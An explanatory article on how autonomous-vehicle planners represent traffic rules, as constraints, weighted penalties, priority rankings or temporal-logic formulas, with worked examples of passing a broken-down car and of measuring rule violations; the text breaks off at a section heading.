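# Traffic Rules as Constraints or as Rewards in Autonomous Vehicle Planning

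## How a driving planner chooses a trajectory and where a rule can enter

The planner is the part of an autonomous vehicle's driving software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds, and it keeps revising that choice as the traffic changes. Legislators wrote traffic law for human drivers, in ordinary language and with exceptions that call for judgement. A planner works with numbers, so someone has to put each rule into a form it can compute with. There are several ways to do this, and they can make the same car behave differently on the same road.

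An autonomous vehicle is driving on a street with one lane in each direction and a solid line between them. A broken-down car blocks its lane, and the oncoming lane is empty as far as its sensors reach. The vehicle can wait behind the car, perhaps for an hour, or cross the line, pass the car and return to its lane.

The law on this depends on the country. Under Rule 129 of The Highway Code, British drivers must not cross a double white line if the line nearer to them is solid, but they may cross it to pass a stationary vehicle if necessary and if the road is clear. The Maryland Motor Vehicle Administration's driver manual says a double solid yellow line prohibits passing in both directions. It permits left turns across the line but lists no exception for a stopped car. Passing the broken-down car therefore looks like a breach in Maryland, although it is lawful in Britain. An engineer who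 encodes only "do not cross a solid line" for Britain creates a conflict that British law avoids.

Robotaxi fleets have had both kinds of trouble. In December 2025 Zoox recalled the software on 332 vehicles. Its filing, published by the US road-safety regulator as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (NHTSA, 2025), lists 62 cases in just over three months of a vehicle crossing a lane line unnecessarily at or near an intersection. One cause was mislabelled double-parked vehicles. A video in ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo car caught driving in wrong lane amid World Cup traffic* (2026) shows a Waymo robotaxi stopped to the left of a double yellow line. Herger (2026) reports the opposite failure in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, counting 23 Waymo cars lined up behind a van in San Francisco and blaming the double solid line. That is one blogger's interpretation of a video, and no video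 can show how Waymo's planner represents the line.

### What the planner receives and returns

Developers commonly split planning into three layers. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes them as route planning (which roads to take), behaviour planning (whether to follow, change lanes or yield) and trajectory planning (the exact short-term motion). A trajectory is a path with the vehicle's position and speed at each moment. The broken-down car is mostly a problem for behaviour and trajectory planning.

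*Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu et al., 2018) describes a planner that the Chinese company Baidu had installed on dozens of cars. The planner receives a detailed map, the vehicle's position, the road users that the sensors have detected, and a prediction of where those road users will go. It returns a trajectory that covers at least eight seconds or 200 metres, which a separate controller carries out.

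To find a path, the Apollo planner lays rows of points across the road ahead, joins points in neighbouring rows with smooth curves, and gives every curve a cost. If $s$ is the distance along the lane and $f(s)$ is how far the path lies to one side, the cost is

$$C_{total}(f) = C_{smooth}(f) + C_{obs}(f) + C_{guidance}(f)$$

The smoothness term is a weighted sum of the squares of the first three derivatives of $f$, so swerving raises the total. The obstacle term is zero at a comfortable distance from an obstacle, grows as the path comes nearer, and jumps to a very large value inside a safety buffer. The guidance term is $\int (f(s)-g(s))^2\,ds$, where $g(s)$ is the ideal line, usually the centre of the lane. A search picks the chain of curves with the lowest total, and an optimiser smooths the result. The planner then chooses the speed along the path in the same two steps. The textbook *Principles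 of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents it as common practice in robotics to search broadly for a collision-free path and then refine it.

On the blocked street, the guidance term gives no penalty to a path down the middle of the lane, but that path runs into the car, so the obstacle term gives it a prohibitively large one. The guidance term penalises a path that swings out for every metre it spends away from the centre. That penalty is the same whether the line on the road is solid, broken or absent, because none of the three terms, as written, contains the rule.

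### Costs, constraints and the two basic problems

The *state* records the vehicle's position, heading and speed at one moment, and usually those of nearby road users. An *action* is a command such as a steering angle or an acceleration. A model of the vehicle computes the next state from the current state and action, and repeating this step produces a trajectory. A *policy* is a function that assigns an action to every state.

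A *cost* is a single number to minimise, and a *reward* is a cost with the sign reversed. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), a paper on planning around hidden road users, the cost of a policy is a running cost over the planning horizon plus a terminal cost for the vehicle's final state. The terminal cost matters on the blocked street because waiting behind the car for eight seconds adds little running cost, and most of the harm of never arriving lies beyond the horizon. The planner in *LookOut* (2021) treats distance travelled as a reward and subtracts it from the costs of getting close to other vehicles, leaving the lane and braking harshly.

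A *hard constraint* is a condition that every admissible trajectory must meet, whatever its score. A *penalty* is an amount subtracted from a trajectory's score for breaking a rule, and other gains can outweigh it. The planner in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2020) uses both. It treats physical limits as hard constraints, discarding any trajectory that exceeds the car's maximum acceleration or curvature, but only penalises trajectories that exceed the speed limit or overrun a stop line. Fan and colleagues instead called traffic regulations a "non-negotiable hard constraint".

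The term used for a rule does not reliably show whether the planner treats it as a constraint or a penalty. *Integrated Behavior Planning and Motion Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) classes solid lines as "non-traversable" but enforces them through penalty terms, so the vehicle could in principle cross one if doing so improved the other terms enough.

With $\tau$ for a trajectory that the vehicle can physically drive, $C_0$ for the main cost (say, delay) and $C_1, \dots, C_n$ for the others (say, the extent of a line crossing), the two basic problems are these:

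| | Weighted sum | Constrained problem |
|---|---|---|
| Task | minimise $C_0(\tau) + \sum_i w_i C_i(\tau)$ | minimise $C_0(\tau)$ subject to $C_i(\tau) \le d_i$ for every $i$ |
| What somebody must choose | the weights $w_i$ | the limits $d_i$ |
| The solid line | a price $w_1$ per unit of crossing | a limit $d_1 = 0$ |

The weights set the trade-off between delay and crossing the line. If delay is in seconds and crossing is in metres, $w_1$ fixes how many seconds of delay one metre over the line is worth. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) object in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that such weights depend heavily on the scenario, are easy to misinterpret and often need rescaling before tuning.

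A planner that treats rules as hard constraints doesn't have to weigh them against other goals, but its problem may have no solution. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) gives a case close to the blocked street, in which the vehicle is going too fast to stop and must either hit an obstacle or cross a double solid line. If hard constraints forbid both, no trajectory is admissible and the planner has nothing to return. Because a moving vehicle will do something regardless, the paper drops the notion of infeasibility and has the planner choose the least bad option.

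Halder and colleagues keep the strict problem and add fallbacks. A nominal planner searches for a trajectory that meets every requirement. If it finds none, a second program may try to repair the plan, and then a third searches for the trajectory with the least serious violations. Because such a manoeuvre deliberately breaks a rule, they want a remote operator or an automatic checker to approve it. Without approval, the vehicle performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

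### Planning on the road and training beforehand

Apollo's planner solves its optimisation problem afresh in every planning cycle. Developers can instead train a policy, usually a neural network, in advance. In *imitation learning*, they adjust the network until its output matches recorded human driving. In *reinforcement learning*, the network drives, mostly in simulation, and an algorithm adjusts it to raise the total reward it collects. The usual mathematical model for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward and the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds limits on the expected value of one or more other quantities, such as the amount of line crossing. Because these limits apply to averages, a policy can satisfy them and still cross lines on some drives.

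Once training is over, the vehicle only has to evaluate the network, which is quick. But the rule affects the vehicle's driving only if the network learned it during training, and no inequality remains for an inspector to read or a regulator to tighten. Halder and colleagues similarly note that learning-based methods run fast but typically lack formal guarantees.

Some systems combine the two. In *A Collaborative Multi-Modality Interaction for VLA-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a trained model proposes several trajectories of eight points each. An optimiser then adjusts them using a map of driving risk, built from the objects and road areas the sensors have just detected. The system picks the trajectory with the best score. The second stage needs no retraining, so a developer could presumably add a term for solid lines there even if the trained model had never learned to respect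 them.

### Four places for the solid line

Halder and colleagues use the blocked lane as their running example. They compare five trajectories on three requirements written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time. Each number is a level of violation, and zero means the trajectory meets the requirement.

| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the car and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 |
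| Pass the car without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Pass, get furthest ahead, do not return | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Stay in the lane and avoid the car | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Stay in the lane and hit the car | 1 | 4 | 0 |

**A rule can enter as a limit.** If the collision and lane columns must both be zero, only one trajectory remains, and the vehicle waits. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) gives solid markings as an example of a rule that a planner can include directly as a constraint. *Overview of Tools Supporting Planning for Automated Driving* (2020) describes a geometric version, in which the rule becomes an obstacle in the space that the planner searches, so the vehicle treats a painted line much as it would treat a wall.

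**A rule can enter as a weighted penalty.** Suppose the planner gives progress a weight $w_p$ and staying in the lane a weight $w_l$, and penalizes collisions heavily enough to rule them out. Passing and returning then incurs a penalty of $w_p + w_l$, and waiting incurs $5w_p$, so the vehicle passes whenever $w_l < 4w_p$. If the lane weighs three times as much as progress, the penalty for passing is $4w_p$ and the vehicle passes. If it weighs five times as much, the penalty is $6w_p$ and the vehicle waits. Neither Rule 129 nor the Maryland manual specifies which ratio is right.

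A rule can enter the planner as a rank in an order of priority. Halder and colleagues put collision avoidance first, progress second and the lane third, so the best trajectory is to pass and return to the lane. If the lane ranks above progress, the vehicle waits. Published orders differ on where to rank the solid line. Reyes Castro and colleagues, in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013), put the solid centre line below a ban on driving on the pavement and above the rule on direction of travel. Veer and colleagues, in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), rank the solid line at the edge of the road above the rules on speed. In one of their scenarios, the vehicle is slow enough to stop behind another car, so it gives up speed and halts. In another, it crosses the solid line and overtakes on the shoulder.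 In their scenario with a double-parked vehicle, there is enough room to pass within the lane, and the planner finds a trajectory that keeps every rule. Censi and colleagues call their ranking a rulebook, and it may leave some pairs of rules unranked relative to each other.

A rule can enter a planner through human data. Developers can infer a reward or a constraint from recorded driving, or ask people which of two trajectories they prefer. Censi and colleagues suggest learning quantities such as the clearance a car should leave beside an obstacle, so that the vehicle fits in with local habits while safety rules keep priority. Recordings of drivers passing broken-down cars would teach a system that passing is acceptable. Depending on what else the recordings contain, it might learn to cross a solid line when the lane is blocked, or that solid lines matter little in general. Using data doesn't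 determine the form of the learned rule, which may be a limit, a weight or a rank, or may be implicit in the parameters of a policy.

### What each choice commits the vehicle to

An engineer who picks one of these forms also commits to how the vehicle will behave in situations other than the blocked street. Under a limit, the vehicle waits however long the delay and however empty the road, unless someone has written in an exception. Under a penalty, the vehicle will cross if the benefit is large enough, and the same trade-off applies in situations nobody tested. A ranking fixes in advance which rule gives way, however large or small the amounts at stake. A system that learns from people picks up their habits, including the unlawful ones. The main question about traffic rules in planning is what these commitments are worth and when two of them lead to the same behavior in practice.

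*Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) found no consensus on how, or how far, autonomous vehicles should follow prioritised driving rules. An engineer at the manufacturer usually writes the rules into the planner. Censi and colleagues, themselves engineers at the self-driving company nuTonomy, wanted national or global regulations to fix the most important priorities, those concerning safety and liability, after public debate. They would leave the rest to manufacturers. Their production system had about 15 rules, and they estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including minor ones such as "do not scare farm animals".

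A fleet operator may also have a say, for instance by approving a deliberate violation in the scheme of Halder and colleagues. A passenger in a hurry may have one too. Suppose the lane has weight 5 and progress has weight 1, so that the vehicle waits behind the broken-down car. If the passenger picks a "faster" setting that doubles the weight on progress, the cost of passing becomes 7 and the cost of waiting becomes 10. The vehicle now crosses the solid line, even though the passenger did not change the rule about solid lines. With a hard limit, or a ranking that puts the lane above progress, the vehicle would still wait under the same setting.

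## Writing a road rule as a formula a computer can check

People easily understand the rule against crossing a solid line, but an autonomous system can't apply it until someone defines "crossing", as Manas and Paschke (2023) note in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*. It could mean that a tyre touches the paint, that a mirror hangs over it, or that the whole car is on the other side. Halder and colleagues use geometry to define the related idea of staying in the lane. They approximate the vehicle's outline with three discs, measure how far the discs reach to either side of a reference path, and assume a lane of constant width. If the lane is 4 metres wide, the vehicle is in it as long as it reaches no more than 2 metres to either side of the path, wherever the paint is.

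### From the legal text to the formula

*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) divides the work into four steps and applies them to German motorways. The first step is to collect the legal sources: the German road traffic regulation (StVO), the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions, and advice from lawyers. The next is to restate each rule in precise ordinary language, including when it applies. Lawyers can still read and correct the rule at this stage. One paragraph of law may need several such statements. Section 4(1) of the StVO, for instance, covers both the distance to the car ahead and when a driver may brake.

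The third step is to define *predicates*, statements about the traffic scene that are true or false at a given moment, such as "these two vehicles are in the same lane". Each predicate needs a function that computes it from positions, speeds and a map. The last step is to combine the predicates into a formula.

The second and third steps require most of the legal judgement, since somebody has to replace vague phrases with numbers. The table shows some of the choices made in the motorway paper and its sequel, *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022).

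| Phrase | Test |
|---|---|
| Congestion | at least three vehicles ahead in the lane, each at 10 km/h or less |
| Only slightly faster than the lane to the left | less than 20 km/h faster |
| Impeding the flow of traffic | 54 km/h or more below the speed the vehicle could drive, with no slow vehicle ahead |
| Stopping at a stop sign | no faster than 0.1 m/s for three seconds, within a metre of the line |
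| Able to stop for a yellow light | can stop before the intersection without braking harder than 4 m/s² |
| Endangering a vehicle with right of way | making it brake from within 15 metres, entering its path less than a second before it arrives, or entering within half a second after it has left |

Both papers list these numbers as user-defined parameters, so an engineer can change one without touching the formula.

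### Operators for time

A predicate describes one moment, but most traffic rules concern a stretch of time or a sequence of events. Temporal logic expresses these rules with a few operators. Below, $\varphi$ and $\psi$ stand for any statements, and the interval $[a,b]$ is measured from the current moment.

| Operator | Symbol | True now if | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at every moment in the interval | always below 50 km/h |
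| eventually | $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at some moment in the interval | back in the lane within 8 seconds |
| until | $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\,\psi$ | $\psi$ holds at some moment in the interval, and $\varphi$ holds up to then | behind the stop line until the light is green |
| once | $\mathbf{O}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ held at some moment between $a$ and $b$ ago | a car cut in during the last 3 seconds |

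An operator without an interval covers the rest of the recording or plan, except "once", which covers everything back to the start. The formulas also use "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$) and "if … then" ($\Rightarrow$). In logic, "if A then B" means "not A, or B", so a vehicle satisfies such a rule whenever A is false.

Halder and colleagues apply three short formulas of this kind to the blocked lane: always avoid collisions, eventually make progress, and always stay within the left and right bounds.

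Several logics share these operators. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can state the order of events but not how long they last. Metric temporal logic (MTL), which both motorway and intersection papers use, adds time intervals. Signal temporal logic (STL) builds its predicates directly from measured quantities, so it can also give the margin by which a trajectory keeps or breaks a rule.

### The safe-distance rule in full

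In the wording of Maierhofer and colleagues, a vehicle must keep enough distance to avoid a collision even if vehicles ahead of it in its lane stop suddenly. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too short, the autonomous vehicle has a fixed time $t_c$ to restore it. Their formula, with the predicate names shortened, is

$$\mathbf{G}\Big(\text{same lane} \wedge \text{in front} \wedge \neg\,\mathbf{O}_{[0,t_c]}\big(\text{cut-in} \wedge \mathbf{P}(\neg\,\text{cut-in})\big) \Rightarrow \text{safe distance}\Big)$$

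Here $\mathbf{P}$ means "at the previous moment". The formula requires a safe gap at every moment to any vehicle ahead in the same lane, unless that vehicle began to cut in during the last $t_c$ seconds. The software checks this separately for every vehicle within sensor range.

Two vehicles are in the same lane if they occupy at least one lane in common, so a car straddling a line counts as being in both lanes. A vehicle is in front if its rear bumper is further along the road than the autonomous vehicle's front bumper. A vehicle is cutting in if it occupies the autonomous vehicle's lane and at least one other, and is pointing towards the autonomous vehicle's path from one side.

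The gap is safe if it is larger than

$$d_{safe} = \frac{v_e^2}{2|a_e|} - \frac{v_o^2}{2|a_o|} + v_e t_d$$

where $v_e$ and $v_o$ are the speeds of the autonomous vehicle and of the one ahead, $a_e$ and $a_o$ are their hardest possible braking, and $t_d$ is the autonomous vehicle's reaction time. The first term is the distance that the autonomous vehicle needs to brake to a standstill. The second is the distance that the other vehicle covers while doing the same, and the third is how far the autonomous vehicle travels before it reacts. Maierhofer and colleagues set the braking limits to 10 and 10.5 m/s² and the reaction time to 0.3 seconds. If both vehicles drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the safe distance is 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11 metres. With a reaction time of one second it would be about 32 metres.

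Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s cuts in 6 metres ahead of an autonomous vehicle moving at the same speed. When the car first enters the lane, "cut-in" is true and was false a moment before, so the expression inside the "once" operator is true. The operator stays true for the next $t_c$ seconds, which Maierhofer and colleagues set to 3. During that time the "if" part of the rule is false, so the formula does not require a safe distance from that car. After that, the autonomous vehicle must have its full safe distance. Gentle braking at 0.4 m/s² would be enough, because after three seconds the gap would have grown to 7.8 metres and the lower speed would have reduced the required distance to about 7.3 metres.

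The clause $\mathbf{P}(\neg\,\text{cut-in})$ makes the three-second exception start when the other car begins to cut in. Without it, the exception would last as long as the other car straddled the line, plus another three seconds. The formula does not require the autonomous vehicle to brake during the exception, though, and a car that drifts out and cuts in again restarts the three seconds.

Halder and colleagues reuse the rule as the fifth of twelve specifications for their planner. They write the exception as

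$$\neg\,\mathbf{O}_{[0,10]}\big(\text{cut-in} \wedge \mathbf{O}_{[1,1]}(\neg\,\text{cut-in})\big)$$

The interval $[1,1]$ means "exactly one step ago" and replaces $\mathbf{P}$. The window is ten steps of 0.2 seconds each, so the vehicle has two seconds to restore its distance instead of three. Three seconds would be fifteen steps, which is the entire planning horizon. A vehicle that is still too close 2.5 seconds after a cut-in complies with the three-second version of the rule but violates the two-second version, although both are based on the same paragraph of German law. The operators in the planning paper also cannot refer to anything before the start of the planned trajectory, so a cut-in that began earlier would not count unless the software stores it separately.

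### Testing the formulas on recorded traffic

Maierhofer and colleagues present nine motorway rules. They checked eight of them on more than 2,500 vehicles in the highD dataset of drone recordings from German motorways. They could not check the ninth, which concerns traffic joining from access ramps, because the recordings contain no such traffic.

| Rule | Vehicles that kept it |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 62.9% |
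| No unnecessary braking | 94.9% |
| Speed limits | 77.9% |
| Not impeding traffic | 99.8% |
| Not driving faster than traffic on the left | 99.2% |
| All eight rules | 36.6% |

The other three rules, on stopping, on reversing and U-turns, and on leaving a corridor for emergency vehicles, had perfect scores. None of those situations came up in the recordings, and a rule of the form "if A then B" counts as kept when A never happens. The scores show that the formulas raised no false alarms, but not whether drivers obey the rules when they apply.

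More than a third of the vehicles failed the safe-distance test, even though it assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which suits a computer better than a human driver. With a more human reaction time, even more would have failed. Either these drivers followed more closely than the law allows, or the formula is stricter than the law as courts apply it. We can't tell which from the recordings. Either way, an autonomous vehicle that obeyed every formula would drive differently from most of the traffic around it. Maierhofer and colleagues think that this need not slow the traffic, since such a vehicle reacts faster.

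Maierhofer and colleagues did the same for five intersection rules, covering stop signs, traffic lights, giving way to the right, priority signs and left turns. At two intersections recorded by drone, nearly all vehicles obeyed the priority and left-turn rules, and about 90% obeyed the stop-sign rule. The researchers call 90% comparatively low, because most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign and so complied automatically. Those that broke the rule mostly rolled through slowly or stopped on or just past the line. In simulated traffic, about 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late, but this may be due more to the simulator than to how people drive.

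These five rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, police hand signals and obstructed views, which are much of what makes a city intersection difficult. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, found no comprehensive formalised set of traffic rules in the literature. The two German papers together print fourteen rules, and more are online.

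### Exceptions, permissions and rules that override others

Manas and Paschke distinguish a violation from an exception, where a rule does not apply or another rule overrides it. On the blocked street, a planner in Britain should therefore record no violation for passing the car, but a planner in Maryland has to decide whether to accept one.

An exception can go into either half of an "if … then" rule. "If A and not E, then B" is logically the same as "if A, then B or E". The cut-in exception is in the first half of the safe-distance rule. Manas and Paschke put theirs in the second half. Their rule for red lights, slightly shortened, is

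$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{red light} \Rightarrow \text{stopped before the line} \vee (\text{emergency vehicle behind} \wedge \text{crosses the line})\big)$$

This formula allows a vehicle to cross the line on red to let an ambulance through, but a vehicle that stays put and blocks the ambulance also satisfies it. The duty to make way needs a separate formula. Halder and colleagues give one that requires the vehicle to move aside and slow down whenever an ambulance is close.

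Temporal logic sorts trajectories into those that keep a rule and those that break it, and has no separate way to express permission. This can distort the law. Article 38 of the Chinese road traffic regulations allows vehicles to pass on green. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a formula that requires a vehicle near the junction, with nobody ahead who has priority, to be moving within two time steps. The formula is a useful test for a self-driving car that hesitates for no reason, but it is stricter than the law because it makes passing on green an obligation.

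*Deontic logic* has separate operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. Something is forbidden if it is obligatory not to do it, and permitted if it is not forbidden. *Defeasible logic* deals with exceptions. Its rules hold normally, and a conclusion stands unless a stronger rule that also applies supports the opposite. In these terms the British rule on solid lines could look like this:

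1. If the line is solid, crossing it is forbidden.
2. If the line is solid, a stationary vehicle blocks the lane, crossing is necessary and the road is clear, crossing is permitted.
3. Rule 2 is stronger than rule 1.

In ordinary logic, rules 1 and 2 contradict each other on the blocked street. In defeasible logic, rule 2 overrides rule 1 there, and rule 1 applies again as soon as an oncoming car appears. A legislator or engineer can later add a stronger rule about police officers without rewriting the first two. With temporal formulas alone, they would have to add the new exception to every formula it affects.

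Researchers have applied deontic logic to Queensland's overtaking rules, and *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes how their work settles exceptions and conflicts by setting priorities among the rules. Manas and Paschke object that this work covers only explicit norms (written rules, signs and markings) and leaves out customs that drivers learn from experience. When priorities settle a conflict in defeasible logic, the defeated rule has not been broken, whereas a planner that uses a rulebook knowingly breaks the lower-ranked rule and tries to break it as little as possible.

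Someone has to notice that two rules conflict before deciding which takes priority. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes a way to search for conflicts automatically. The method turns each rule into a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks attached, and runs several automata in parallel to find rules that may conflict.

### Languages for writing rules, and automatic translation

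LawBreaker includes a language for stating traffic law from the driver's point of view. Its variables include "vehicle with priority ahead" and "stop line within this distance", so the same formula works on any map. Sun and colleagues could express 57 of the 60 Chinese rules they examined and test 24 in a simulator. Their software searched for traffic situations in which Baidu's Apollo system would break a rule. Apollo broke 14 of the 24, and 173 of the generated test cases ended in accidents.

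A formula in such a language can still be a poor version of the law. The yellow-light formula requires a vehicle less than 3.5 units (presumably metres) before the stop line to nearly stop within three time steps, whatever its speed. A car doing 50 km/h cannot stop in that space, and if it brakes anyway, it will stop in the junction. The German formula instead depends on whether the vehicle can stop in time with moderate braking, which takes about 24 metres at 50 km/h.

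*μDrive* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) offers a rule language for passengers. Each rule has a triggering event, optional conditions, one or more actions, and an event that ends it. One example raises the maximum speed by 10 km/h when the car enters a motorway in Madeira, if there is no rain, fog or snow, and ends when the car leaves the motorway. The source given for this point of Portuguese law is a Reddit post. A μDrive rule changes the planner's settings, and the planner then works as usual, whereas a temporal formula is used to evaluate trajectories.

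μDrive has no ranking of rules. If a new rule would give a setting a different value from one that an active rule has already fixed, the software ignores the new rule, so the result depends on which event came first. A direct command from the passenger overrides any rule and switches off those that conflict with it. The available actions include permission to use the adjacent lane, and even an instruction not to comply with traffic signs, which Wang and colleagues admit may be dangerous in general.

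The researchers tested μDrive on ten simulated scenarios in which Apollo had broken Chinese traffic law, crashed or failed to arrive. Apollo alone passed between 0% and 40% of the runs in each scenario, and with μDrive it passed all of them. But the researchers wrote the rules themselves for failures they already knew about, and in some cases sent stop and start commands during the drive. The experiment shows that the language can control the planner, but it did not test whether an ordinary passenger could write a good rule.

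Language models can write some of these formulas. *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) uses a model to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic step by step, guided by examples in its prompt, with a person in the loop. The researchers report high accuracy on a set of rules they collected from various sources, even with little data. Newer models would probably do better. The errors to worry about are those that leave a formula grammatical, because a grammar check won't catch them. Experts have made such errors in formulas they wrote by hand, turning a permission into a duty or leaving out a condition on speed. A model also can't get the right number of seconds from a legal text that doesn't specify it.

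### Whether people can check a formula

People who work with the formula have to be able to read it. Halder and colleagues cite two user studies that question how interpretable STL is. They reply that in engineering practice, experts write the formulas, or algorithms derive them from data. This addresses who writes the formulas, but lawyers, regulators and judges may also need to know whether a formula matches the law, and most of them are not experts in logic.

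The stop-sign rule from the intersection paper shows how easy it is to misread one:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{passing the line at a stop sign} \Rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,3]}(\text{stop line in front} \wedge \text{standing still})\big)$$

(The full version also excludes intersections with working traffic lights.) In this formula, "once" has no time limit and reaches back to the start of the recording. If a recording contained two stop signs, a vehicle that stopped properly at the first and drove straight through the second would satisfy the formula, although most readers would take it to require standing still for three seconds at every stop sign. The researchers avoid this problem by assuming that each recording contains only one intersection, and readers need to know that assumption to understand the rule.

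A precise restatement of a rule in ordinary language gives lawyers something they can check, but someone must still make sure that the formula means the same as the restatement. *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, 2017) first states rules abstractly, leaving terms such as "maintaining safe distance" open, and then makes each term concrete in steps that a proof checker verifies. The proof checker also generates the program that monitors the vehicle. Such a proof can rule out mistakes between the abstract rule and the program, but it can't show that the abstract rule is what the legislature meant.

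### Whether "reasonable" can be a formula

Maierhofer and colleagues explain that traffic law uses vague words such as "reasonable", "safe" and "necessary" because courts must be able to decide cases with little evidence, and few witnesses can say how many metres apart two cars were. An autonomous vehicle records the scene around it, so a precise rule is practical for such vehicles. A sceptic can object that the law is vague because nobody can list in advance everything that matters, so any formula will misstate it.

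The usual reply to the sceptic is that people can dispute and revise a stated threshold. If a court finds three seconds too generous after a cut-in, an engineer can change $t_c$ the same day. A following distance that a neural network has learned from data is harder to revise because, as Manas and Paschke point out, changing it requires slow and expensive training. This seems a good answer for words that express a degree, such as "slightly faster" or "safe distance". The threshold will be arbitrary for borderline cases, as speed limits already are.

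This answer is weaker for the British rule that a driver may cross the line "if necessary". Whether crossing is necessary depends on factors such as how long the stopped car ahead will stay there, whether anyone is sitting in it and whether there is another way round. An engineer could write "stationary for 60 seconds with its hazard lights on", which would be definite and open to dispute. But that condition would wrongly exclude a car whose hazard lights don't work because its battery is dead, and changing the 60-second threshold would not help. The engineer would have to keep adding conditions as new cases turned up.

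For some rules, no threshold exists. Article 65 of the Chinese regulations requires drivers to obey the instructions of ferry staff, and Sun and colleagues left it out as too vague for their language. This rule is hard to formalize because the ferry worker decides on the spot what the driver must do and gives the instruction by voice or gesture. A formula could contain the predicate "follows the instruction", but the vehicle would still need software that understands the instruction. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes an experimental system that uses a language model to interpret written law. The system retrieves the regulations that apply to the scene, and the model interprets them and advises the planner, for example to stop for a school bus with flashing lights. The model also explains its advice in ordinary language, which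 a lawyer can read more easily than a formula, but the system has no fixed condition that anyone can check before the drive.

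## Measuring how far a trajectory breaks a rule

On the blocked street in Maryland, every trajectory that passes the broken-down car breaks the rule on solid lines. A formula that is only true or false can't distinguish a quick pass from a drive down the wrong side of the road to the next junction, because both are violations. Ranking the quick pass higher requires a *violation measure*, a function that is zero when a trajectory keeps the rule and grows with the seriousness of the violation.

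Censi and colleagues define a rule as any function $r$ that assigns each outcome a non-negative number. If $r(x) = 0$, the outcome $x$ complies fully, and if $r(x) < r(y)$, then $y$ breaks the rule more seriously than $x$. The engineer who picks the function must therefore decide what makes one breach worse than another, which the wording of a traffic rule often doesn't specify.

### Three measures of speeding

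Censi and colleagues illustrate the choice of measure with a speed limit of 45 km/h. The crudest measure is 1 if the car ever exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. A second measure is the time the car spends above the limit. A third multiplies that time by the difference between the car's highest speed on the trajectory and the limit.

Suppose an autonomous vehicle is overtaking a lorry that is doing 40 km/h. A car has closed up behind the lorry, so the vehicle can't drop back, and oncoming traffic will arrive in ten seconds. The vehicle must gain another 25 metres before it can pull in. At 45 km/h this would take 18 seconds, so it has to speed. It would take 9 seconds at 50 km/h and 2 seconds at 85 km/h, ignoring the time needed to accelerate.

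| Measure | 50 km/h for 9 seconds | 85 km/h for 2 seconds | Smaller violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 | 1 | a tie |
| Time above the limit (s) | 9 | 2 | 85 km/h |
| Time × excess speed (s · km/h) | 45 | 80 | 50 km/h |

The binary measure applies the full penalty at the first km/h over the limit and adds nothing for going faster, so delay or comfort will decide how fast the vehicle goes. Timing the breach is arguably worse here, because the vehicle can shorten the breach by driving faster. The third measure gives the answer most people would probably want, but it applies the top speed to the whole period. With a limit of 45 km/h, a car that does 46 km/h for nine seconds and 65 km/h for one second scores 10 × 20 = 200, while a car that does 55 km/h for all ten seconds scores 100. Adding up the excess second by second would give 29 and 100, which reverses the order.

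The same choice arises for collisions. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring harm by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes as hard as it can. Halder and colleagues give the collision rule only two levels in their experiments on simulated traffic, although they note that finer ones are possible. If every trajectory ends in a collision, that rule ranks them equally, and the choice between a gentle impact and a violent one depends on lower-ranked rules.

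Binary checks remain in use. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) evaluates driving against 25 rules, marking each one as kept or broken at each time step. One rule requires a gap of about 0.6 metres to any other vehicle, so at any one step, gaps of half a metre and one centimetre count as equal violations.

### Robustness

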